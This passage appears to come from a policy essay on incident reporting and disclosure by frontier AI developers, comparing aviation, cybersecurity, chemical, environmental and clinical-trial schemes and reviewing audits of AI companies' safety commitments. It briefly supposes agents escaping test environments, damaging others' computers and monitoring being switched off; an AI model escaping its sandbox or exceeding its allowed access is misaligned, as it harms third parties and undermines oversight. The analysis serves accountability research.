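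If a report reveals a hazard, NASA alerts whoever can remove it. It had sent 7,436 alerts by the end of 2023, or about one for every 278 reports. NASA cannot order repairs, but recipients often respond. After a 2023 alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport said it would enlarge the painted X on a closed area and move it closer to the runway edge. Another alert led the FAA to correct a discrepancy between the charts that pilots and controllers used for the same holding pattern. NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter of lessons from the reports.

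Pilots have a personal reason to report to NASA. If a pilot has broken a rule, the FAA can still record a violation, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent, and it must not have involved a crime, an accident or evidence that she is unfit to fly. The FAA must not have found her in violation during the previous five years, and she must have sent NASA a report within ten days of the event or of when she should have become aware of it. The FAA may not ask NASA who sent a report, and NASA may not reveal the sender's identity to the FAA.

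A similar rule for AI would protect an engineer who left a test network connected to the internet by mistake and reported it within ten days, but not one who switched off the monitoring to finish sooner or one whose agent had already damaged a stranger's computers. Excluding accidents prevents people from using the scheme to avoid responsibility for harm. It also means that the success of ASRS is evidence about how to collect reports of near misses and honest mistakes, but provides little evidence about how to get people to report accidents.

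NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received about 400 reports a month at the start and 8,841 a month in 2023, or 106,087 for the year. These numbers are good evidence that aviation staff trust NASA with their names, but they don't show that ASRS has made flying safer, since NASA's briefing includes no estimate of how many accidents would have happened without it. Britain, Canada and Brazil have set up similar schemes, which shows that other authorities find the model attractive but not that it prevents accidents.

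The number of reports cannot measure danger. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, a reference article on the scheme, warns that people often treat the database as statistically valid when it is not. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, but the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet in 2020, so the fall does not show that each flight became safer. Staff may also become more willing to report. If they report 10% of 1,000 near misses one year and 20% of 800 the next, the number of reports rises from 100 to 160 even though there were fewer near misses.

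Comparing AI developers raises the same difficulty. A developer that discloses ten incidents may be more dangerous than one that discloses two, or it may monitor its agents more closely and hide less. Ranking companies by their disclosed incidents would penalise the candid ones.

### A protected channel that lost its contributors

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects US companies from lawsuits for sharing threat information in the ways it permits. One channel is Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service from the federal cybersecurity agency CISA. Participants' computers exchange technical signs of an attack, such as the address of a server that distributes malicious software.

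The number of federal participants in CISA's threat sharing program rose by more than 15% in 2019 and 2020, and the number of non-federal participants rose by 13%, according to DHS OIG (2022), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. The audit also found that CISA had made limited progress on improving the quality of the information. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve threat sharing program issues* reports that the inspector general later found a 56% drop in participants, from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and a 93% drop in the number of indicators they shared.

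Companies had the same protection from lawsuits in 2022 as in 2020, so a lack of protection cannot explain the decline. The inspector general attributed most of the decline in indicators to one federal agency, which stopped contributing, citing unspecified security concerns about transferring data to AIS. The inspector general also blamed CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors. FedScoop points out that the 2015 law called on the department to promote sharing.

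This second reason is more worrying for AI. A channel with hundreds of participants depended mainly on one of them. The Frontier Model Forum's six-member pilot could likewise lose most of its value if the developer with the most advanced model left.

AIS is only one way to share threat information, and some participants may have moved to others. Mondaq's *IG Report Finds Cyber Info Sharing Works But Barriers Remain* summarises a joint review by several inspectors general, which found sharing under the 2015 law adequate overall. The decline of AIS therefore shows that legal protection is not enough to sustain a particular channel, but not that protection is useless.

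The protection has also become uncertain. The law was due to lapse on 1 October 2025 (Friedman, 2025, *DHS inspector general raises concerns over CISA indicator sharing program*). A few days earlier, DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) found that CISA had met the law's requirements but had no final plan for AIS after the law expired. Congress revived the law that November, but only for a short period. A company that must hire staff and connect its software to take part has less reason to do so if the legal protection may soon end.

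AI developers would find it harder to be candid than participants in Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) do. AIS participants share information such as the addresses of malicious servers, which embarrasses nobody and is immediately useful to any recipient. A developer that described how an agent escaped its test environment would reveal its own mistakes, and other companies would need the context to use the account.

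### What investors punish

Developers fear for their reputations, and share prices are one way to measure the damage. In *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) examined 276 cyber-attacks on 156 publicly traded US companies between 2010 and 2015. They counted an attack as disclosed if the company announced it before outsiders discovered it, or at the same time, and as withheld if the company had known for at least two days and said nothing until an outsider revealed it. In the remaining cases, the company said or implied that the attack had caused no material damage. The price changes below are averages, adjusted for the movement of the overall market.

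| Type of attack | Number | Price change, first 3 trading days | Price change, first 30 trading days | Average severity, from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed by the company | 143 | −0.33% | −0.72% | 4.32 |
| Withheld, then discovered | 47 | −1.47% | −3.56% | 4.92 |
| Immaterial | 86 | +0.27% | +0.95% | 3.08 |

The declines after voluntary disclosure are small enough to be due to chance, unlike those after discovery. Disclosure may not be the reason for the difference, because the withheld attacks also appear to have been worse and would probably have caused larger declines however the news came out. The companies' own estimates of the damage averaged 1.81% of market value for withheld attacks and 0.62% for disclosed ones, although only 32 companies in these two groups gave an estimate.

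Amir and colleagues tried to separate the cost of an attack from the cost of hiding it, but got conflicting results. Among the 38 companies that published a damage estimate, those that had withheld news of an attack lost about 2.3 percentage points more in the first days than the damage explained. This suggests a penalty for concealment, but the result is only weakly significant.

Their other test used state laws that require companies to notify the authorities of certain breaches. Companies incorporated in states with these laws withheld 11.8% of attacks, compared with 19.0% elsewhere. The laws affect whether a company discloses but should not affect how much damage hackers do, so the difference can help isolate the effect of concealment. With this correction, the separate penalty disappeared. But the test is too imprecise to settle the question, because the 11.8% amounts to about six withheld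 attacks out of 51 and the estimated effect changes from positive to negative between the 3-day and 30-day periods.

The study also applies Dye's theory, in which companies with bad news hide among those that have none, to estimate when managers speak. A manager discloses if the loss from doing so is smaller than the discount investors already apply to a silent company. At the threshold *x*, the two are equal:

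*x* = *p* × *H*,

where *p* is the probability investors assign to a hidden attack and *H* is the average loss from one. If disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and the threshold, the threshold is twice their average, or 1.44% over 30 days. Taking 3.56% for *H* gives *p* = 1.44/3.56, or about 40%. Without the assumption of an even spread, the figure could be as low as 20%. On either estimate, managers wait until investors are already suspicious.

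Investors seldom have grounds for that much suspicion. Public companies disclosed about 300 attacks in those six years, while the telecommunications company Verizon counted more than 20,000 breaches across the US private sector. Companies under closer scrutiny were more open, with an average of 14 financial analysts following those that disclosed an attack and 10 following those that withheld one. Frontier developers get a lot of attention from journalists and researchers. This should push them to disclose incidents that leave traces outside the company, but it helps less with capabilities that only their own testers have seen.

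The results are reassuring about minor AI incidents but much less so about serious ones. If disclosing an incident would reduce a developer's value by 3%, and outsiders had a one in four chance of discovering it anyway, concealment would be the worse choice only if discovery reduced the company's value by more than 12%. That is over three times the average decline after a withheld attack. The study also could not include attacks that nobody discovered, so it omits the cases where concealment succeeded.

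The companies in this sample were also victims of the hackers. A developer whose agent breaks into another organization's network causes the harm, so customers may be less forgiving. Share prices could still understate the developer's reputational loss, because an incident at Google DeepMind is only one of many things that affect the value of its parent company, Alphabet.

### Promises without penalties in the chemical industry

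In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. Members accepted codes containing more than 100 management practices, and ten principles, one of which was to report chemical hazards promptly to officials, employees, customers and the public.

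The codes told companies which procedures to have but set no pollution targets. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association threatened to expel companies that persistently ignored the programme, but a board member quoted in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had not expelled any company for ignoring the programme when King and Lenox evaluated it.

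They could evaluate it because US law requires factories to publish how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. Their data cover 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they estimated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would normally release, and scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below that level.

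Companies were more likely to be members if they had well-known names or polluted more than others in their line of business. Both groups had a lot to gain from a better public image. After 1990, members improved their scores more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but that method relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. It is safer to conclude that members did no better than other companies than that the programme made them worse.

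Industry-wide emissions fell by nearly half over the period. In one set of estimates, the yearly rate of reduction rose after 1990 by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 points among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have increased public scrutiny of non-members. If so, joining relieved members of some of the pressure that led other companies to improve.

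Companies choose whether to join a self-regulation program, so members and non-members are hard to compare. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger addressed this in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, using data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for factors that affect a company's decision to join but don't directly affect pollution at the plant in question. For example, local political pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join, but would not by itself reduce pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana. They found that members' plants did not reduce their pollution relative to comparable plants. Some of their estimates show an increase, but its size differs between the working paper and the published article, so the lack of improvement is the more reliable finding.

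A natural remedy is to have outsiders check companies' claims, and the association made third-party certification compulsory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions from members' and non-members' plants before and after this change, using 821 plants over 15 years, and found no discernible effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

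Certification may have failed because auditors checked whether companies followed their own procedures without checking whether those procedures reduced pollution. Frontier developers' safety frameworks are similar in that each company writes its own and decides what counts as an unacceptable risk. An outside auditor could confirm that a developer ran every test in its framework and still learn little about how dangerous the model is.

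Responsible Care dealt more with companies' conduct than with disclosure, so it is indirect evidence about disclosure. But it shows that a public commitment can attract companies that want protection from criticism, and that membership alone is a poor sign of good conduct. Outsiders discovered this only because a separate law made every plant publish its emissions. Without those figures, the association could have claimed credit for the industry's overall improvement.

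### Companies that turn themselves in

Under the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) Audit Policy, a company can avoid the punitive part of a fine if it finds its own violation, reports it promptly and corrects it. The company must have found the violation independently of any investigation already under way.

Under this bargain, companies mostly report relatively minor violations. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared violations that companies had reported themselves with violations that the EPA had found through ordinary enforcement. The self-reported violations were more likely to be failures in reporting duties, such as a missing form, and less likely to be emissions violations.

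Even self-reports of minor violations can reveal something about the company that makes them. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that disclosed violations and promised to police themselves went on to comply better with the rules and improve their environmental performance. It also found that regulators treated self-reports as a sign of a well-run company and moved their enforcement effort elsewhere, which on average seems to have been a sensible use of inspectors' time.

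The average result may not apply to every facility. At least in the 2008 draft of the study, Toffel and Short found strong evidence of fewer abnormal toxic releases among facilities with clean records, but no such evidence among facilities with a history of problems. A self-report from a company with a bad record was therefore a poor reason to scrutinize it less. It is also unclear how much reporting changed the companies, since those that were already improving may have been more willing to report themselves.

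Inspections could also matter because a company has more to gain from confessing if it thinks an inspector would find the violation anyway. Some research finds that fear of discovery is the main motive for self-reporting, but other research finds no link between inspections and use of the Audit Policy.

An AI developer that reported only minor faults could gain a similar reputation for openness. Officials could detect this by making the same comparison as Pfaff and Sanchirico. If government testers consistently find more serious problems in a developer's models than the developer reports, its reports are probably selective. An agency that relied entirely on self-reports could not make this comparison.

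### A legal duty that nobody enforced

Medicine provides an example of compulsory disclosure where the penalty is only theoretical. A 2007 US law requires sponsors of many drug and medical device trials, including companies, universities and hospitals, to post summary results on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within a year of a trial's completion. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 for each day the results are late.

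*Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due between March 2018 and September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of the trials and by the time of the study for 64%, which left more than 1,500 trials without posted results. The median time from completion to submission was 424 days, 59 more than the law allows. At $10,000 a day, fines for a 59-day delay could reach $590,000, but the FDA had not fined anyone.

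Compliance is worse than disclosure theory would suggest. Sponsors have to register their trials in advance, so anyone can see which trials exist and when their results are due. This makes missing results easy to notice, as a public list of safety tests would for AI developers. Goldacre's group also ran a website that named sponsors with overdue results, but compliance did not improve after July 2018. A missing result puts pressure on a sponsor only if someone with power over the sponsor reacts, and patients rarely check a manufacturer's record on a government website when choosing a drug.

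The study has no comparison group of trials without a legal duty, so it cannot show how many results the law added. A missing result also does not prove that a sponsor was hiding bad news, because some may have lacked staff or misunderstood the rules. Companies complied better than universities and similar sponsors, and organisations that ran many trials did much better than those that ran few. That counts slightly in favour of a disclosure law for frontier developers, which are wealthy companies with legal departments.

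The FDA has since become a little more active. In April 2021 it issued its first formal notice of noncompliance, to Acceleron Pharma, more than 13 years after Congress created the duty.

Enforcing a duty to report AI incidents would be harder than enforcing a duty to report clinical trial results. A registered trial has an expected completion date, so a computer can list overdue results automatically. Outsiders don't know in advance when an incident will occur inside a company, so a regulator couldn't identify missing reports the same way. It would need inspections, access to monitoring records or employees willing to report a breach.

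### How far the comparisons hold for frontier AI

Frontier AI differs from these industries in who would report, how often there is something to report, and which authority stands behind the scheme.

| Scheme | Who reports or takes part | Scale | Power behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Individual aviation staff | 106,087 reports in 2023 | The FAA can fine them or suspend their licences |
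| Automated Indicator Sharing | Companies and public agencies | 135 participants in 2022 | Nobody can compel companies to share |
| Responsible Care | Chemical companies | About 160 members in 1996 | A trade association that expelled nobody |
| EPA Audit Policy | Companies under US environmental law | Many industries | The EPA can inspect and fine them |
| Clinical-trial results | Companies, universities and hospitals | 4,209 trials due in about 18 months | The FDA can fine them but had not done so |
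| Frontier AI | A handful of developers | About 30 public accounts, July to October 2026 | A few state laws and no general federal regulator |

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) depends on reports from individuals, a point that advocates of a similar system for AI sometimes overlook. A pilot who reports a mistake gains protection for her licence, and NASA removes her airline's name, so the report does the airline little harm. When the reporter is a company, its lawyers consider how the report might affect its lawsuits and contracts. A closer copy of ASRS would accept reports from engineers at every AI developer. But engineers have no licence for a regulator to suspend and mainly have to fear their employer, so protection against dismissal would help them much more than the leniency the FAA promises pilots.

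Pilots are also harder to identify from their reports than frontier AI developers would be. A report of a botched approach could have come from any of thousands of crews, whereas a report from a frontier developer could have come from only a few sources.

Aviation staff send so many reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) that its analysts can wait for patterns. Several crews may complain about the same chart before anyone has an accident, and analysts can ignore a report that turns out to be a misunderstanding. There are so few public accounts of unauthorised agent actions that analysts of AI incidents would have to investigate each one. They would need more time and technical access per report than NASA does, and could not rely on later reports to correct their mistakes. There may be many more near misses that have not been made public, and a scheme that collected those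 would come closer to the volume of reports that makes ASRS useful.

The schemes also differ in what happens to those who stay silent. The FAA's waiver of penalties is valuable because the FAA would otherwise impose them, and the EPA can offer to reduce a fine because it imposes fines. NASA can receive reports without any power to punish because the FAA has that power. A purely voluntary AI scheme has a body like NASA to receive reports, but no regulator like the FAA to punish violations. It can promise developers that reporting will not hurt them, but it cannot make staying silent riskier than reporting.

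Nuclear power may be the closest parallel. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US reactor operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged that the institute greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The operators were few, like frontier developers, and an accident at one would have harmed them all. But regulation limited competition between them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was ready to step in if the institute's pressure failed. The institute twice showed the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the commission ordered a shutdown. This is one scholar's account of one industry, with no comparison group, but it suggests that a small group of companies can police itself when a regulator can close a plant. Frontier developers compete for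 the same customers, and the Frontier Model Forum has no such regulator to call on.

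## Audits of what developers promised and published

Researchers could check chemical companies against emissions data and drug sponsors against trial registers. No comparable register lists the safety tests that frontier AI developers run, so researchers have mostly had to judge whether developers keep their promises by reading and scoring what the companies publish.

### The White House commitments

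Seven companies made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more followed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous capabilities, share information about risks with governments and each other, guard unreleased models against theft, and report publicly on their models' abilities and limits. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked all 16 companies against the commitments.

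The research team split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the original text. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple came last with 13%. The final version of the study gives the average for all 16 companies as 54% in its abstract and 53.3% in its results, up from 52% in the preprint. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%.

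Seven of the indicators concern public reporting. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, and all but Apple listed uses they consider inappropriate. But OpenAI, the top scorer, did not earn the point for reporting its models' limitations. Disclosure theory predicts roughly this pattern when capabilities attract customers and weaknesses put them off.

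The companies earned 34 of 64 possible points for information sharing (53%), but this total makes their sharing look better than it is. Every company got a point for joining a forum, because all of them belonged to a consortium that the US AI Safety Institute had set up. Only seven got the point for belonging to a forum that evidently passes on information about risks. Nine earned the point for sharing with other companies, and only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the one for sharing with government. Without the point for joining a forum, the total is 18 of 48 (37.5%). The evidence stops three months before the Forum's members signed their sharing agreement, so some of them might do better now.

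The companies did worst on protecting *model weights*, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them has the model. Eleven companies scored zero on all three indicators, and only Anthropic described a programme for detecting insider threats. The average was 17%. (The results section gives 22.9%, but the company scores add up to eight points out of 48, which is 17%.)

### When silence counts as failure

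A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate published evidence. The company may have broken its promise, or it may have kept it and said nothing. Suppose a company keeps a share *q* of its promises and publishes proof for a share *d* of those it keeps. Its score is then

*q* × *d*.

A company that keeps all its promises but documents only 17% of them would get the same 17% score as one that keeps only 17% of its promises and documents all of those, even though the two companies pose very different risks.

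Public reporting is the exception, because a company keeps that promise by publishing. For public reporting, *d* is 1, and the score measures compliance fairly directly if the researchers found every document. They may have missed some, because Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies remove old documents from their websites and bury important ones several layers deep.

Companies could object that they never promised to publish evidence for the other seven commitments, and that describing how they guard their weights could help a thief. Wang and colleagues reply that the commitments were prominent public promises by companies that claim to support transparency. They also point out that at least one company satisfied each security indicator, so others could presumably publish something similar without much risk. This argument is convincing for basic facts, such as whether a company has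 a programme against insider threats, but would be less so if the rubric demanded details of how the programme works.

The rubric can also be too generous. Companies averaged 92.2% on marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of them made no models that produce either and got the points automatically. The other half averaged 83.9%. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partners with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The researchers awarded points for any constructive step because the promise was too vague to support a stricter test.

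A developer could get a perfect score without the commitments having changed anything it did. The first seven signatories averaged 69.0% and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%, although both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already suited the commitments better. It was similarly hard to tell whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme changed companies' behaviour.

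Future commitments could be easier to audit. Wang and colleagues recommend that each one state what evidence would show it has been fulfilled, and that companies report their progress, for instance six months after signing. Anthropic already keeps a web page that matches its commitments to its actions. Such a page reduces the number of mistaken scores of zero, but the company still decides what counts as fulfilling a commitment.

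### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The White House study covered a single point in time. An annual index from researchers at Stanford and other universities gives some idea of change over time, although it covers much more than safety. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for what they disclose about their main model. The indicators cover the data and computing power used to build the model, its capabilities and risks, and how people use it.

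The index's average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. That year, IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the sample were all in a middle group that averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid the lowest scores but have little reason to aim for the highest.

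The fall from 58 to 41 may partly reflect changes in method. In 2023 the researchers collected public information themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, which disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators per company. For 2025 they rewrote the indicators and assessed some companies for the first time. Seven companies submitted reports that year, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* also presents the drop in light of the new criteria.

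New companies cannot account for all of the drop, because the scores of several companies that appear in both years fell sharply. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and OpenAI's fell by 14 points. Harder questions could explain part of these losses. The clearest evidence of a retreat is when a company stops publishing information it used to disclose. AI21 Labs, one of the three best performers, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

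The 2024 improvement also suggests that scoring companies on what they disclose can lead them to disclose more. The public can see from an index which companies are silent on which points, which helps because people are otherwise not suspicious enough of silence. But the effect may not last if companies lose interest after the first rankings make the news.

Another criticism is that the index rewards paperwork. Companies that write their own reports and engage with the researchers score considerably higher, so a low score may partly reflect a failure to answer a request. Wan and colleagues acknowledge the effect but consider it informative, arguing that a company's effort shows how much it prioritizes transparency. That is reasonable for a company as large as Google, which can easily spare the staff. But a lack of effort doesn't show whether a company has anything alarming to hide.

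The index found that companies usually publish the results of their safety tests but too little about their methods for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Such overlap can make a model look safer than it is. For example, a model that learned to refuse 500 particular questions about poisons will do well on a test containing those questions but may still answer reworded versions.

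The two studies rank companies very differently. IBM scored 53% on the White House commitments and 95 on the transparency index. OpenAI ranked first on the commitments but second to last on the index among the six companies assessed every year. Companies earn points on the White House rubric for taking certain safety measures and saying so, while much of the index concerns training data, computing and use. A company can therefore be open about its energy use and vague about whether its model helps people make weapons, or the reverse. Klyman and Bommasani worked on both studies, so where the findings agree, they are not fully independent.

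### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had seven experts grade nine companies in six areas for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), released in July. The experts used evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, drawn from public sources and an optional company survey. Each expert decided how to weigh the evidence, and the institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C.

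| Company | Score, July 2025 | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Information-sharing grade, December 2025 to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | A− to B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | B to B− |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | C to B− |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | D− to D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | C− to D |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | 0.98 | 0.87 | D+ to D |
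| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | C to D |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | C− to D− |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | 0.33 | D− in July 2026 |

The scores of the three leading companies barely changed between December and July. OpenAI's overall grade slipped from C+ to C because its score fell by 0.03, which is too little to be meaningful when experts use their own judgement and the list of indicators changes between editions. xAI's fall from 1.17 to 0.65 is harder to explain that way. Of the eight companies graded both times, six scored lower on information sharing and two scored higher.

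Outsiders cannot check these grades as they can the White House scores, because the institute keeps each expert's grades confidential. It does publish the evidence the experts saw, so readers can form their own view. The panel also sets a demanding standard. One member, David Krueger, called the companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous" in the published results. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns business readers that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model performs in use.

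The institute says it wants to put pressure on companies' reputations, so its grades for information sharing are partly meant to get companies to share more. After three editions in a year, the leading companies show little sign of having responded.

### What became of the Seoul promises

The index also shows whether seven of the 16 companies that committed in Seoul to publish risk frameworks have done so. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks and updated them by June 2026. Z.ai had published none two years after signing, and the Future of Life Institute advised Mistral to publish a full framework.

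Five out of seven is better than the average White House score, perhaps because a framework is a single document and is easy to notice when it is missing. But the seven are not a random sample of the signatories, and the index does not cover the other nine, which include Amazon, Microsoft and Samsung.

The Future of Life Institute found that published frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who can stop a release. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios interpreted this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a replacement.

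A company that promised to have a framework can rewrite it and still satisfy the promise. An auditor who checks only whether the document exists will give it a full score before and after the change. Anyone who kept a copy of the old version can see what changed by comparing it with the new one.

### Late and missing system cards

A late or missing system card leaves outsiders without basic evidence about a model. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March 2025, describing that first version as experimental, and published a card about three weeks later. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI had also used its o3 model in Deep Research, a research tool, while promising to publish the card later.

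Both companies' explanations depend on terms they define themselves. An experimental model can still help someone write malware if the public has access to it. OpenAI's reason is stronger, because a model no more capable than its predecessors probably adds little danger, and because the September 2023 version of the White House commitments applied only to models more powerful than the company's best existing one. But outsiders can't confirm that a model is no more capable without test results, which the missing card would have contained.

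Audits that collect evidence on a fixed date miss delays. The White House study would have given the same point to a card published on the day of release and one published six months later, as long as both appeared by the end of 2024. To measure delays, an auditor would have to record when outsiders first used each model and when the developer published its card.

Disclosure was fuller in 2026, at least among the leading companies. According to Zvi's weekly newsletter, in *AI #195*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol had a system card while users were still forming their first impressions. For Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK's AI Security Institute and a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute published their own evaluations. But Anthropic blacked out key sections of its risk assessment, and outsiders could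 not repeat the tests behind its main safety claims. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) chose this release as an example in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* because it was the most cooperative they could find.

### Testing with and without safeguards

A system card published on time can still omit important test results. A developer can test a model before adding safeguards, to find out what it can do, or afterwards, to find out whether it refuses dangerous requests. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI safety, found that companies rarely publish both sets of results.

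OpenAI reported test results for o1 both with and without safeguards. Anthropic reported results for "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, without defining the term, but not for the versions it released. Google reported results only for the released version of Gemini 1.5. Meta summarized in one sentence its tests of whether Llama 3.1 could help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and did not make clear whether the safeguards were on. Alibaba published only a cursory test of refusals, and DeepSeek's model card for V3 reported no safety tests. The survey covers models from 2024 and early 2025, so it describes past practice.

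To show why both tests matter, Bowen and colleagues examined four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's knowledge from its answers to about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions harmless enough for the models to answer. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests, used a filter to select the 39 most clearly dangerous, and counted how often each model complied.

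| Model | Correct answers on dangerous chemistry | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

GPT-4o complied with dangerous requests at least three times as often as o1, although the two look equally dangerous in the first column. The refusal rates in the second column are similar for o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but o1 has far more knowledge that a poisoner could use. That difference would matter if someone stole the models or found a reliable way around their refusals, so OpenAI would need to guard o1's weights more closely than Google would need to guard Gemini's.

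The figures are rough because they come from only 39 requests, of which 50% is about 20 and 15% is about six. Multiple-choice answers are also a weak guide to whether a model could help somebody make a chemical weapon in practice. Bowen and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration, and their conclusion about reporting holds even if every number is somewhat wrong.

One objection is that a developer needs only one good argument for safety, so if a model cannot do anything dangerous, it hardly matters whether it refuses. Bowen and colleagues answer that the refusal test is still useful because the developer will probably put similar safeguards on its next model, which may be more capable. A second objection is that a version without safeguards is dangerous to create and store. Bowen and colleagues accept this and recommend restricting who can use it. Developers that give models with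 weakened safeguards to CAISI have evidently decided they can manage the risk.

The companies or their government testers may well have the missing results but not have published them. Bowen and colleagues propose that developers state publicly whether a model crosses each danger threshold and send the details to a government institute, which would write a public summary.

Outsiders can sometimes find problems by reading the documents closely. Meta described some of its hacking tests as running "without guardrails", but its own report showed the models still refusing requests. The tests therefore probably understated what the models could do. Readers could discover this only because Meta published enough detail to show that its description was wrong.

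### Reproducible evidence or confidential review

In most sciences, other researchers test a claim by repeating the work. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that in AI safety, the claims with the greatest consequences are often the hardest to reproduce. Anyone can rerun a standard image-recognition test, but a developer may state that its model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons without publishing the questions it used or defining "meaningful".

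They want NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, to require authors to list every claim that a frontier model is safe enough and to assign each claim to one of three tiers. In the first tier, authors publish everything others need to rerun the test. In the second, the evidence is too dangerous to publish, so authors show it to a confidential panel that publicly states whether it is adequate. In the third, nobody outside the company can see the evidence. Authors may still mention a third-tier claim, but may not use it to argue that the model is below a danger threshold or ready for release.

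In an invented example, a paper reports that safety training raised a model's refusal rate on a public test from 71% to 94%, which anyone can check. It also claims that the model stayed below a danger threshold on 2,400 confidential questions, which a panel reviews. Finally, it mentions 90 days of use without a worsening pattern of incidents. Nobody can verify this last claim, so it counts only as background.

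The tiers deal well with the usual defence of secrecy. A developer that cannot publish its questions about pathogens can still show them to five to seven qualified people, and if it refuses, readers can give its claim less weight. The same principle could apply to the Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers, which let developers keep the details of alarming results within a small group without requiring them to weaken their public claims in return.

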